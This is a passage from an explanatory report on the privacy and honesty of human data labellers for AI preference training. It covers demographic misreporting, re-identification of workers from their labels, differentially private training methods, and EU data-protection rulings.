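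At work, people seem more likely to keep quiet. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said everyone "just tries to stay strong". At another company, men who said AI-generated pornography disturbed them either moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Speaking up got some of the men out of that work, but a worker on a platform that pays by the task can lose income by leaving a project, so she has more reason to say she is fine.

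If people are less candid when they can be identified, support that depends on them reporting how they feel will work less well. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists ways to protect red-teamers, including monitoring their mood, encouraging breaks, and letting them opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. If a platform records mood scores under a worker's name and also decides who gets the next project, she may report a good mood even when she is upset. A button that lets her skip a task without giving a reason or losing pay would help her even if she never told anyone how she felt.

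## Do workers tell the truth about who they are?

Some AI developers ask workers for their age, gender, politics or religion as well as their judgments. A worker who is guarded about her opinions may be just as guarded about these facts, and she may give false answers to protect herself or to get work. Nobody seems to have measured how often workers on AI projects do this, but evidence from surveys suggests false answers could be common enough to make comparisons between groups less reliable.

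### Why preference datasets include demographics

If a preference dataset contains no information about the people who chose the answers, nobody can check whether, for example, religious and non-religious people want different things from a chatbot. To make such checks possible, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Many of the conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion. A code links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

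Kirk and colleagues simulated letting panels of 100 Americans pick one model for everybody, then looked at how much other participants liked it. All-white panels seemed to pick better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse ones for non-white participants. The researchers could see this difference, which an overall average would have hidden, because participants' profiles included their ethnicity.

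Two other projects collected demographics for similar reasons. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had American raters all judge whether the same 350 chatbot conversations were safe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | DICES (350 conversations) | Community Alignment |
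|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,500 | 123, of whom 104 passed quality checks | 3,603 |
| Asked about | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English, countries of birth and residence | Age group, gender, ethnicity | Age, gender, ethnicity or immigration status, education, politics |
| Could decline to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least on politics and in some countries ethnicity |
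| Other protection | Informed consent, codes for names, checks for personal details, a ban on identifying people | A consent form covering the demographic questions | An instruction to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details |

Community Alignment told workers in its instructions that the goal was anonymous data. Strictly, the data are pseudonymous, because the dataset keeps each worker's comparisons together (a median of 67 per person).

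PRISM and DICES both relied on what participants said about themselves. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants by country, using details stored on Prolific, but some then reported being born or living in countries the project had not recruited from. The researchers kept these participants in the dataset and suggest that some of the stored details were outdated or wrong. A passport check could verify a worker's age or nationality, but not her politics or religion.

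### Lying for privacy

Workers have reasons to distrust personal questions. In *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, Xia, Wang and colleagues report a 2016 survey of 435 MTurk workers, 194 in the United States, 181 in India and 60 elsewhere. In reply to open-ended questions, workers described phishing, malware, stalking and targeted advertising, and worried that requesters would combine their answers into profiles. People in different countries reported the same problems, so the researchers suspect that these affect the whole platform. They also cite news reports that politicians had used MTurk to gather data on workers and their Facebook friends and then matched it to voter records. A worker who has read about this may well hesitate to answer a question about her politics, even from a university.

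For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed American MTurk workers and received about 150 usable responses. One question asked which types of question "will cause you to answer untruthfully", and workers could tick as many as they liked. Fifty-two per cent ticked age, 41.5 per cent gender and 32.2 per cent education.

The paper's introduction describes this as nearly half of workers reporting that they lied about demographics, which is easy to misread. The 52 per cent is the share of workers who say that questions about age will lead them to answer untruthfully. It doesn't measure how many ages in a dataset are false, because the survey didn't ask how often anyone had lied. Someone who once gave a false age to a requester who seemed suspicious could have ticked the same box as someone who always lies about their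 age.

The survey itself also shows signs of poor answers. Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete, and some careless ones may remain. About 70 per cent of respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with earlier research, cited in the same paper, that found workers' median earnings were $1.77 an hour.

The reasons workers gave for answering untruthfully make sense. Almost 80 per cent said they would do so if a question felt like a violation of their privacy, and 17 per cent if they feared the answer might be used against them. Huang and colleagues quote a worker on Reddit who claimed to answer thoughtfully 99 per cent of the time, except about mental health. Requesters had been known to call the police for a welfare check, and the worker would not risk that "for an extra $2".

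Fear for their privacy may not explain workers' answers about age, though. They ticked age almost three times as often as mental health (18.4 per cent), which most people consider more private. Perhaps some were thinking of surveys open only to people of a certain age.

### Lying to get the work

A worker who wants to qualify for a task has a reason to lie even if she trusts the requester. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on MTurk and found that a substantial number of people misrepresented themselves to meet the entry criteria. Workers were told the criteria in some studies and inferred them in others, either from having been turned away once or from their experience of similar studies.

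The problem is worst for rare groups. Suppose a project wants members of a small religious minority, and 20 of 1,000 workers belong to it. If only 5 per cent of the other 980 falsely claim to belong, the project recruits 20 real members and 49 impostors, so 71 per cent of its participants are impostors. If half of the 1,000 workers had belonged to the minority, the same rate of lying would have made fewer than 5 per cent of the participants impostors.

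A randomised experiment reported in Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* gives an idea of how many people lie when they have the chance. In a control group, 52.2 per cent of people said they had recently had a flu shot. The share rose to between 62 and 63 per cent among those told they needed a recent shot to qualify for a payment of $5, $10 or $20. It fell to between 42 and 47 per cent among those who could qualify only if they had not had one.

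The researchers estimated that between 10.5 and 22.8 per cent of the people who would otherwise have been ineligible lied. The top figure comes from the $5 group, where 63.1 per cent claimed a shot, 10.9 points more than in the control group. If 47.8 per cent of the $5 group had not really had one, as in the control group, then 10.9 points is 22.8 per cent of them. The share of all participants who lied was about half as large. One of the researchers adds in Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* that the size of the payment made no difference, so lower pay would probably not make workers more honest, at least within the range tested.

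AI projects give workers similar reasons to lie. The vendor for Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on a worker's country and education, so some workers could have gained by overstating their education. There is no evidence that any did. After the first round, the project also recruited from groups it had too few of, and a worker who learned which groups those were would have known what to claim. On Outlier, people in Kenya already work through rented European accounts, so the account details are wrong about where they live and probably much else.

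More recent measurements come from health surveys, which can catch false answers by listing illnesses that don't exist. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality Between Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel* (2024) found that 14.4 per cent of 6,750 MTurk respondents claimed to have an invented condition, against 0.5 per cent of 4,134 KnowledgePanel respondents. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having "Syndomitis" or "Chekalism"* (2023) reports a rate of 25 per cent among what seems to be much the same group of MTurk workers.

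Neither figure is a rate of lying, because someone who ticks boxes without reading will also claim to have chekalism. The results also can't be applied to Prolific or Outlier, which recruit and check people differently. They do suggest that the platform matters a lot, since the rate on MTurk was about 30 times that on the KnowledgePanel. Removing people who claimed a fake illness improved the MTurk data, but it also reduced the number of respondents who identified as Hispanic, so a developer who uses this kind of filter should check how it changes the mix of respondents.

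### What false answers do to the results

When workers misstate which group they belong to, the measured difference between groups can shrink even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. Suppose two equally large groups of workers compare answers A and B, and 70 per cent of the first group prefer A, compared with 50 per cent of the second. A fifth of each group claims to belong to the other. Of the people who say they are in the first group, 80 per cent really are, so the share who prefer A is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66 per cent. Among those who say they are in the second group, the share is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70, or 54 per cent. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20.

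If a share m of each group switches, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2m) times its true size:

measured gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

If half of each group claims to belong to the other, the measured gap disappears. A smaller gap also takes more people to detect. With one choice per person, a study would need about 93 people per group for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the 20-point gap, and about 260 for the 12-point gap. DICES had between 21 and 25 raters in each of its four largest ethnic groups. Each rater judged hundreds of conversations, which helps detect a gap, but more conversations can't correct a rater's false description of herself.

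False claims of membership distort results more for rare groups. In the example of the religious minority, suppose 70 per cent of the 20 real members prefer A, and 50 per cent of the 49 impostors do. The project would report that about 56 per cent of the minority prefer A. A real difference of 20 points between the minority and everybody else would look like a difference of about six points.

In the first example, 60 per cent of workers across both groups prefer A whatever they say about themselves, so false answers do not harm a developer who trains one standard reward model on all the labels. They do harm projects that compare groups, give some groups extra weight or train different models for different people.

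All this assumes that people who lie about their group have the typical preferences of their real group, which may not be true. If the fifth of the first group who claim to be in the second all prefer B, while the fifth of the second who claim to be in the first are typical of the second, 80 per cent of the claimed first group prefer A, compared with 40 per cent of the claimed second group. The measured gap is then 40 points, twice the true one. People who hide their religion, for example, could easily be those who disagree with most of its members, so a researcher can't assume that the true difference is larger than the measured one.

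### Getting more honest answers

A project can remove much of the incentive to lie by asking about demographics last. Kirk and colleagues asked before the conversations began, while the DICES raters described themselves after finishing their work. But on MTurk, a requester can reject submitted work and pay nothing for it, so the requester would have to approve the work and tell the worker so before asking about demographics.

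Asking workers who they are at the end of a task doesn't help when the project needs particular people from the start. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, so someone presumably had to know roughly who the raters were before they began. A platform can instead ask everyone for a general profile at sign-up, before workers know which traits will be in demand. Barring people from trying again after a project turns them away would also help, since Chandler and Paolacci found that workers learn from being excluded.

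Workers who can skip a question have less need to lie to protect themselves, which is the other motive, and a missing answer does less harm than a false one. If a fifth of each group in the example declined to answer instead of switching groups, and were otherwise typical, the gap would stay at 20 points and the comparison would lose only a fifth of its sample. Nobody seems to have tested how many workers who would otherwise lie choose to skip the question. Optional answers don't help with workers who lie to qualify for a task, because they can't qualify by leaving the question blank.

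Many workers decline to answer questions about who they are. In Community Alignment, 18.3 per cent of the Americans would not give their ethnicity and 7.9 per cent would not state their politics. In Brazil, only 1.4 per cent withheld their ethnicity, but 12.1 per cent withheld their politics. A question that seems routine in one country may therefore feel intrusive in another. Missing answers also limit what can be claimed about a dataset. Even in the American subset that Meta balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, ethnicity is missing for 16 per cent of the workers.

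Another approach is to ask workers less personal questions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how offensive a particular person would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. With only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the person's demographics, including race, gender, politics and sexual orientation, cut the error to 0.79. The error was the same when the model instead used answers about the person's life online, such as which kinds of sites they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem. Using both cut the error to 0.69, but more than nine in ten of the combined sets of answers belonged to a single person.

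Fleisig and colleagues also found that a person's race, the social media they used and their view of toxic comments together predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographics. Asking only about these three would spare workers questions about their sexuality or religion, though they would still have to give one demographic detail, their race.

The result may not carry over to preference labels. A worker's view of toxic comments is closely related to how she rates offensive ones, but there may be no equally useful question for predicting whether she prefers a blunt answer to a polite one. Fleisig and colleagues warn that substitutes for demographic questions could introduce distortions of their own. The substitutes also can't show whom a dataset represents, so a developer who wants to say that Muslims helped train its model has to ask workers whether they are Muslim.

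Requesters can also take the simpler step of explaining why they ask for personal information. Huang and colleagues recommend telling workers briefly why a project needs it and that nobody will hold their answers against them. Xia and colleagues go further, recommending that every task have its own privacy policy stating who the requester is, what data they collect and what they will do with it. Both suggestions are based on fears that workers described, but neither team tested whether explanations make answers more truthful.

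A labelling platform could test whether workers tell the truth about their age, since it often has their dates of birth from identity documents. It would ask all its workers for their age, giving an explanation to a random half, then compare the answers with the documents and publish only the error rate for each half. To avoid making workers more suspicious, the platform would need to get their consent to the comparison and promise that a wrong answer would not affect their work. Some workers might then answer more honestly than usual, so the test would probably underestimate the error rates.

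## Can a worker be recognised from labels, and can this be prevented?

An AI developer, or anyone who downloads a public preference dataset, usually sees a code instead of a worker's name, but may still be able to tell that one person produced two sets of labels, and may even learn who she is. Telling workers apart takes only their labels and some statistics. Naming one also takes outside information, such as a public profile, a leaked platform file or a colleague who knows she worked on the project. (Whether the law treats a coded label as personal data is a separate question.)

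### From a code to a name

A worker can sometimes be identified from her ID code alone. Requesters and workers on MTurk knew each other only by a 14-character code, and most people assumed that Amazon used it nowhere else. *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (UT Austin News, 2013) reports that researchers at six universities found that Amazon attached the same code to everything a person did on its site. A web search for a worker's code often turned up her product reviews and wish lists, and often her name and photograph too.

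Anyone who had published labels next to these codes had therefore unintentionally exposed some of the workers. In *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, which announced the finding, Lease (2013) urged colleagues not to post worker codes online and noted that some workers had already asked for this. Amazon told him that it was unlikely to break the link and would probably try to educate workers instead. The labels played no part in this leak, which would not have happened if Amazon had given each worker a random code used only for labelling.

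Demographic answers can single a worker out even when her ID is a random code. Suppose a project asks 700 workers in one country for their age group, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, with 5, 2, 5, 4 and 5 possible answers. That allows 1,000 combinations. If each combination were equally likely, about half the workers would be the only person in the dataset with theirs. Real answers cluster, so people in common groups would share their combination with more workers, but a member of a small minority could easily be the only one with hers.

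If a worker's combination of personal details is unique among the 700 workers, a relative or colleague who knows that she took part may be able to recognise her and could then read every label under her code. The combination does not reveal her name, because many other people in the country share it.

### Writing style and habits of choice

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested how well a model can recognise workers from what they write. They trained BERT, a small language model, to assign each question or sentence to one of a dataset's five most productive writers or to "other". They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's items that the model found with the share of its guesses that were right. A perfect score is 1.

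On CommonsenseQA, a set of about 11,000 questions by 132 workers, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 at recognising each of the top five writers. It scored about 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, who produced 24 per cent of that dataset. It did much worse on MNLI, where 380 workers had written about 400,000 items, and scored below 0.5 for each of the top five.

These scores measure how well a model can tell known workers apart within one project. They don't show that it could find the same person in another dataset, and BERT may have picked up on workers' favourite topics as well as their style. But BERT is far weaker than current models, which would probably score higher on the same test. Preference datasets also contain a fair amount of writing by workers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that workers on Community Alignment explained 44 per cent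 of their choices, so someone with the median 67 comparisons may have written about 30 short explanations.

Clicks carry a fainter personal pattern. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eight datasets in which people had disagreed, for instance about whether a text was hateful. Each model had a separate set of numbers for each worker, learned from that worker's labels. This helped most on four datasets, each with more than 50 workers, where it improved predictions of individual workers' labels by 4 to 17 per cent. The task most like preference labelling was choosing the funnier of two texts, where one model's accuracy rose from about 54 to 58 per cent.

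If knowing the worker helps to predict her label, the label must carry some information about the worker. Deng and colleagues did not try to identify workers from their labels. As a made-up example, suppose worker 4172 picks the more formal answer 70 per cent of the time and everyone else does so half the time. An observer who has learned this from one dataset finds 67 such choices under an unfamiliar worker code in another dataset. If the choices are hers, they will typically multiply the odds that she made them, rather than one particular other worker, by about 250.

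That would be enough to identify the worker if there were only two candidates. Among 3,603 equally likely candidates, the size of Community Alignment's workforce, the chance that she is the right one is only about one in 15. Several unrelated habits together could identify her if they stay the same from project to project, but nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels.

### What a trained model gives away

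Most people never see the labels, only a model trained on them. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack for preference data that compares the model's probabilities for an answer with those of a reference model.

Researchers tested an attack that tries to detect whether a given comparison was used to train a model. They found that it works better on models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, than on models trained through a separate reward model. They argue that DPO fits the training comparisons too closely, whereas a language model trained through a reward model never trains on them directly. A successful attack shows that developers used a comparison, but doesn't identify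 who made it.

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the answer a worker chose, which she might care about more. Their attacker knows the prompt and both answers, and uses the model's scores to guess which one she preferred. Many such guesses succeed simply because the model has learned what people like, so the researchers counted only how much more the guesses improved on comparisons used in training than on new ones.

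For ordinary DPO, this advantage was between 7.4 and 9.8 percentage points on three datasets. This is a modest leak, and the attacker would still have to find out who labelled that comparison. A public dataset with worker codes is a bigger risk because it shows every choice outright.

### Randomised response, step by step

A worker can hide a choice by letting chance change it some of the time. Warner proposed this method, randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Differential privacy makes the protection exact. A procedure protects a label at level epsilon (ε) if changing that label multiplies or divides the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out the version for a choice between two answers:

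1. The worker chooses A or B.
2. Software keeps her choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise swaps it for the other answer.
3. The developer receives only the result.

With ε = 1, the software keeps the worker's choice with probability 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and otherwise swaps it. Someone who sees an A, and thought both choices equally likely beforehand, should be 73 per cent sure that the worker chose A, but the worker can still say that the software swapped it.

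The swaps shift the totals by a predictable amount. If 60 per cent of workers prefer A, the expected recorded share is 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269, or about 54.6 per cent. A developer who took this at face value would get a reward gap of 0.19 instead of 0.41. But anyone who knows the swap rate can undo the bias:

true share = (0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.60

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides them by 0.462. To estimate the share as precisely as before, the developer needs about 4.8 times as many labels. At a dollar a label, a $100 sample becomes a $480 one. The cost depends heavily on ε:

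| ε | Choice kept | Recorded share when 60% prefer A | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52.4% | 17 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 54.6% | 4.8 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 57.6% | 1.8 times as many |

Randomised response also weakens quality checks. At ε = 1, a worker who gets 90 per cent of gold questions right will appear to get only 68 per cent right. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, her chance of passing falls from 93 to about 34 per cent. The platform could leave answers to gold questions unswapped, but the software would then have to distinguish gold questions from the others, and a worker who inspects it might learn which they are. A written justification usually reveals the choice, which would undo the protection completely.

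Workers might be more candid if they knew that nobody could use any single label against them. Surveys used the method for this reason, but it depends on workers understanding and trusting the swap, and no experiment seems to have tried it with preference labels.

### One label or a whole worker

The guarantee in that table covers one label, and most workers give many. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up privacy losses, the epsilons of a worker's labels add together. Someone with 67 comparisons, each protected at ε = 1, has a total ε of 67. The limit on how far an observer's odds can shift is then e^67, a number with 30 digits, so the guarantee for the worker as a whole is worthless. (Community Alignment's workers chose among four answers, so treating their choices as binary simplifies the case.)

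That is only an upper limit, but a real observer could learn a lot. Suppose a worker chooses between a religious answer and a secular one in each of the 67 comparisons, and always prefers the religious one. After the swaps, about 49 of her 67 recorded choices will still be religious, which makes her general preference obvious even though nobody can be sure about any single choice.

User-level privacy protects all of a worker's labels together, so the results must stay nearly as likely even if every label she gave were different. Randomised response can achieve this only by dividing ε among her labels. With a total ε of 1 across 67 comparisons, the software would keep each choice with probability 0.504, barely better than a coin toss, and the developer would need about 19,000 times as many labels.

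*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this problem. If the number of workers stays fixed, the paper's bound on the error from randomised response grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels each worker gives, even though more data per worker should normally make a model better.

Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, adds noise to the reward model's updates during training instead of to the labels. At each training step, it takes a random batch of workers and calculates the average change each worker's labels would make to the model. It checks that most of these averages are close together, removes outliers, averages the rest, and adds random noise before updating the model. Each worker contributes one average, however many labels she gave, and hiding any one average takes less noise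 when the averages are closer together.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each contributed 50 labels. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries from before and after preference training. With Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the privately trained version won 39 per cent of the comparisons at ε = 3, so the training had made it worse. At ε = 8 it won 63 per cent. But at ε = 8 an observer's odds can shift by a factor of almost 3,000 in the worst case, so the formal guarantee is weak at the setting that produced a useful model.

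The method also has a drawback that the win rates don't measure. It always removes a worker from a batch if her average is far from those of more than half the others, so the worker with the most unusual preferences is the most likely to lose her say in the model. She may also have the most to fear from being recognised.

### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Protecting single comparisons now reduces a model's accuracy much less than it used to. The table shows results on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, so random guessing would get 50 per cent.

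| Method | Protects | ε | Accuracy | Same model without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response (Jiang and colleagues) | One label | 1 | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD (Jiang and colleagues) | Prompt, answers and label | 16 | 55% | 64% |
| Private reward model (Cho and Sun, 2026) | Prompt, answers and label | 1 | 59.4% | – |

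DP-SGD, the standard way to train models privately, limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to all of the model's parameters. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained this way learned little about people's preferences, even at ε = 16, and that training took six times as long as ordinary training.

Swapping a label changes only the strength and direction of a comparison's push on the model along a single line, so PrivDPO randomises only that push. If the correct push is 0.5 and ε = 1, PrivDPO pushes by 1.08 with probability 0.73 and by −1.08 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Randomised response did worse in the developers' tests, partly because the version they used did not correct for its bias.

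PrivDPO's drop of 1.2 points is small, but it was measured on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on each comparison once. Every further pass through the data adds another ε to the total privacy loss. At ε = 0.5, the same model's accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent, though models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reached 63 to 66 per cent. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting a worker's whole set of labels to future work.

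In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise only while training the reward model. Later steps don't use the labels, so they cause no further privacy loss. Cho and Sun also protect the prompt, because people may mention an illness or a legal problem in it. This matters for workers who write their own prompts, as many red-teamers do.

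Their accuracy barely changed with the privacy level, rising from 58.9 per cent at ε = 0.5 to 59.7 per cent at ε = 2. They attribute this to the simplicity of the reward model, a single trainable layer on top of a fixed language model. The results include no version trained without privacy protection, so they don't show how much the protection reduced accuracy. Two other private methods scored 52 to 53 per cent on the same comparisons, though by a somewhat different measure.

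Researchers have also started to work on more complicated labels. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) extends differentially private release from single choices to rankings of several answers.

Whoever trains a model with PrivDPO or Cho and Sun's method still holds the original labels. These methods protect workers from people who study the finished model, but not from the developer or the platform.

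### Simpler protection from developers and the public

Storing names and labels at different companies has few drawbacks. The platform holds the names, the developer holds the labels under random codes, and their contract forbids either to share its half. The developer can still check quality and study disagreement just as well, and can ask the platform to pay worker 4172 or stop sending her tasks. A thief who breaks into the developer's systems also gets no names. But this protection depends on both companies keeping to the contract, and Scale's policy does not commit it to separating names from labels.

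Giving each worker a new code for every project stops people from linking that worker's labels across datasets. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a partial version, in which the company replaces Amazon's codes with encrypted ones in the files researchers download, breaking the link to Amazon profiles. But the encrypted codes also work within CloudResearch's own system, so they may still connect one study with another.

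Fresh codes make quality control harder because each developer has to assess every worker from scratch, which can take hundreds of checked labels per person. The platform could pass on a summary, such as "passed at least 90 per cent of gold questions", provided it is too coarse to identify the worker. It would also need to keep a private list of which codes belong to the same worker, or a banned worker could return under a new code.

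Removing worker codes from published data gives more protection but does the most damage to research. Anthropic's public dataset has no worker codes, so outsiders can't tell whether its disagreements come from a few unusual people or from everybody. They also can't learn individual preferences the way Deng and colleagues did, or check whether a model works for people whose labels it wasn't trained on. When Geva and colleagues ran this check with questions from workers who hadn't contributed to the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by as much as 23 points. A publisher could preserve this one check by dividing the workers into training and test groups before deleting the codes.

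Broader demographic categories leave fewer workers with a unique combination of answers. If the project with 700 workers used three age groups, two genders, three ethnic categories, two levels of education and three political positions, it would have 108 combinations instead of 1,000. If the workers were spread evenly across them, only about one would have a unique combination. But broader categories would hide small minorities, who are often the people whose disagreement the project was meant to record. The project could instead keep the detailed answers private and publish only totals for groups above a minimum size.

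Deleting records early limits what a thief or a curious employee can later find. A platform could delete the list that connects codes to names once it has paid for the work and the time for disputes has passed. The developer could still delete all the labels under a worker's code, and a worker who had kept a secret receipt for her code could still request this. However, the platform could no longer ban her for something discovered afterwards. Deletion also does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

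### Hiding labels from the platform

Most of these measures assume that the platform can be trusted, yet it has the most information and decides who gets work. Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* warns researchers that answers collected with MTurk's own survey template are not anonymous. The answers come with the worker's code so that the requester can approve and pay for them. Amazon also has the worker's name, email address and postal address.

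A developer can keep workers' answers from the platform by hosting the task on its own site. The platform then knows who did the work but learns only whether to pay for it. The developer has to run its own quality checks and send back a result. On an opinion task, even a pass or fail could hint at a worker's views if it depended on agreement with other answers. Separate hosting also fails if the platform records the worker's screen, because the images would show the answers.

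Randomised response protects a worker from the platform only if her own device swaps the label before sending it. If the platform's servers make the swap, the platform sees her real choice. Even with on-device swapping, a screen recorder or session-replay script would capture the original click, which is also a weakness of separate hosting.

Other checks could also run on the worker's device. Software could compare a new selfie with the passport photograph and send the platform only "match" or "no match". It could also count how often the worker pasted text and send only the count. The platform would never hold the images or the recordings, and quality control would still have most of the information it uses.

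The main drawback is that the worker controls the device. Someone who rents out an account has a strong incentive to alter the software so that it always reports a match, and the platform would have no image to check. If the software wrongly rejected an honest worker, the platform would also have nothing to review unless she chose to send the pictures. No labelling platform seems to have published a test of such checks, so it is unknown how many cheats would get past them.

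## What does the law allow platforms to collect?

What a platform may collect depends mainly on where the worker lives. In the European Union, a platform needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, and workers can ask to see the data it holds on them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on the state. A named worker's passport scans and screenshots are clearly personal data under EU law. Labels are less obvious, because a click on "response 2 is slightly better" seems to be about two chatbot answers rather than the person who clicked.

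### Is a preference label personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone can work out who they are.

The leading case on what "relating to" a person means is *Judgment in Case C-434/16* (2017), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the institute that had examined him for all the personal data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Information, including opinions, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers reflected his knowledge and judgment, the institute collected them to evaluate him, and the result could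 affect his career.

Gold questions fit this reasoning closely because a platform uses them to test the worker and may close her account if she fails. Ordinary comparisons fit it less well. In the full judgment, *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the court contrasted exams with representative surveys, which seek information that is independent of the person answering. A developer could argue that it likewise wants to know which answer people in general prefer, rather than what a particular worker prefers.

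A second ruling weakened that argument. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, identified only by codes. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the comments related to the people who wrote them simply because they expressed personal opinions, with no need to examine their content, purpose or effect.

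A choice in an opinion task looks like a personal opinion in this sense. A guideline label is less clearly a personal opinion, because the worker is applying somebody else's rules, but the exam ruling covers it once the platform scores her on it. EU Law Analysis (2017) points out that an examiner's comments are also the examiner's own personal data. That may be the closest parallel, since a worker who grades a chatbot's answer is in the examiner's position. These are all inferences from rulings about exams and banks, not about preference labels.

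### The same label at the platform and the developer

A platform that knows worker 4172's name can identify her, so her labels are probably personal data for the platform. The developer may see only her number. The Court of Justice decided in the SRB case that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the names without being personal for the one that receives the codes.

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, draws two conditions from the ruling for data to count as anonymous. The recipient must be unable to undo the protection, and the protection must actually prevent the recipient from identifying people by other means, such as cross-checking against other data. She reads the ruling as requiring whoever claims that data are anonymous to show that both conditions are met.

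Deloitte received much less information about each commenter than most AI developers get about each worker. Each comment had its own random 33-character code, and the SRB filtered and grouped the comments before sending them, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether two came from the same person. A persistent worker code links hundreds of one worker's choices, often with written justifications and sometimes with the worker's age, ethnicity and politics. If the platform also gives the developer the worker's name, as Scale's policy allows, the labels are clearly personal data for both companies.

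The legal relationship between the companies may also matter. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the British regulator would not judge a recipient separately from the sender if the two jointly decide how to use the data, or if the recipient handles it on the sender's behalf. The EU court did not settle that point.

The court did rule that the duty to inform people arises when their data are collected and depends on what the collector can identify. A platform therefore isn't excused from telling workers that it sends their labels to a developer just because the developer will see only codes. A general description such as "AI developers" may be enough at that stage. But in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the court ruled that someone who asks for her data is normally entitled to the names of the actual recipients. A European worker on a project with a name like "Spoofy Doo" may therefore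 have a legal way to find out who the client is, though a platform would probably object that the name is a trade secret.

The European Commission has proposed writing a recipient-by-recipient test into the GDPR. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies object that the change would go well beyond the court's rulings and significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Member states' negotiators have dropped the test from their draft. *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes this but warns that a new explanatory passage could still encourage companies to treat coded data as anonymous too readily. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the proposal was still before the Council in June, so it had not yet changed the law.

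### Seeing, correcting and erasing labels

If labels are personal data, a worker can ask for a copy of her choices, justifications and scores, and any reviewer comments about her. She probably can't demand the prompts or the chatbot answers, since the Court of Justice held that exam questions are not the candidate's personal data.

A worker also can't use the right of correction to improve her record. Nowak had no right to replace wrong exam answers with right ones, but he could have had the record corrected if the institute had mixed up his script with somebody else's. The equivalent error in a worker's record would be labels that another person entered through her account.

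The right to erasure has more conditions. A worker can demand erasure if, for example, the platform no longer needs her data or she withdraws the consent the platform relied on. A platform that relies on its contract with her can usually keep her labels for as long as the contract requires them, and it may keep records it needs for a legal dispute. The right no longer applies to a dataset once a developer has made it truly anonymous. It is less certain whether the right covers a trained reward model. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which they would assess case by case.

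### Consent or legitimate interests?

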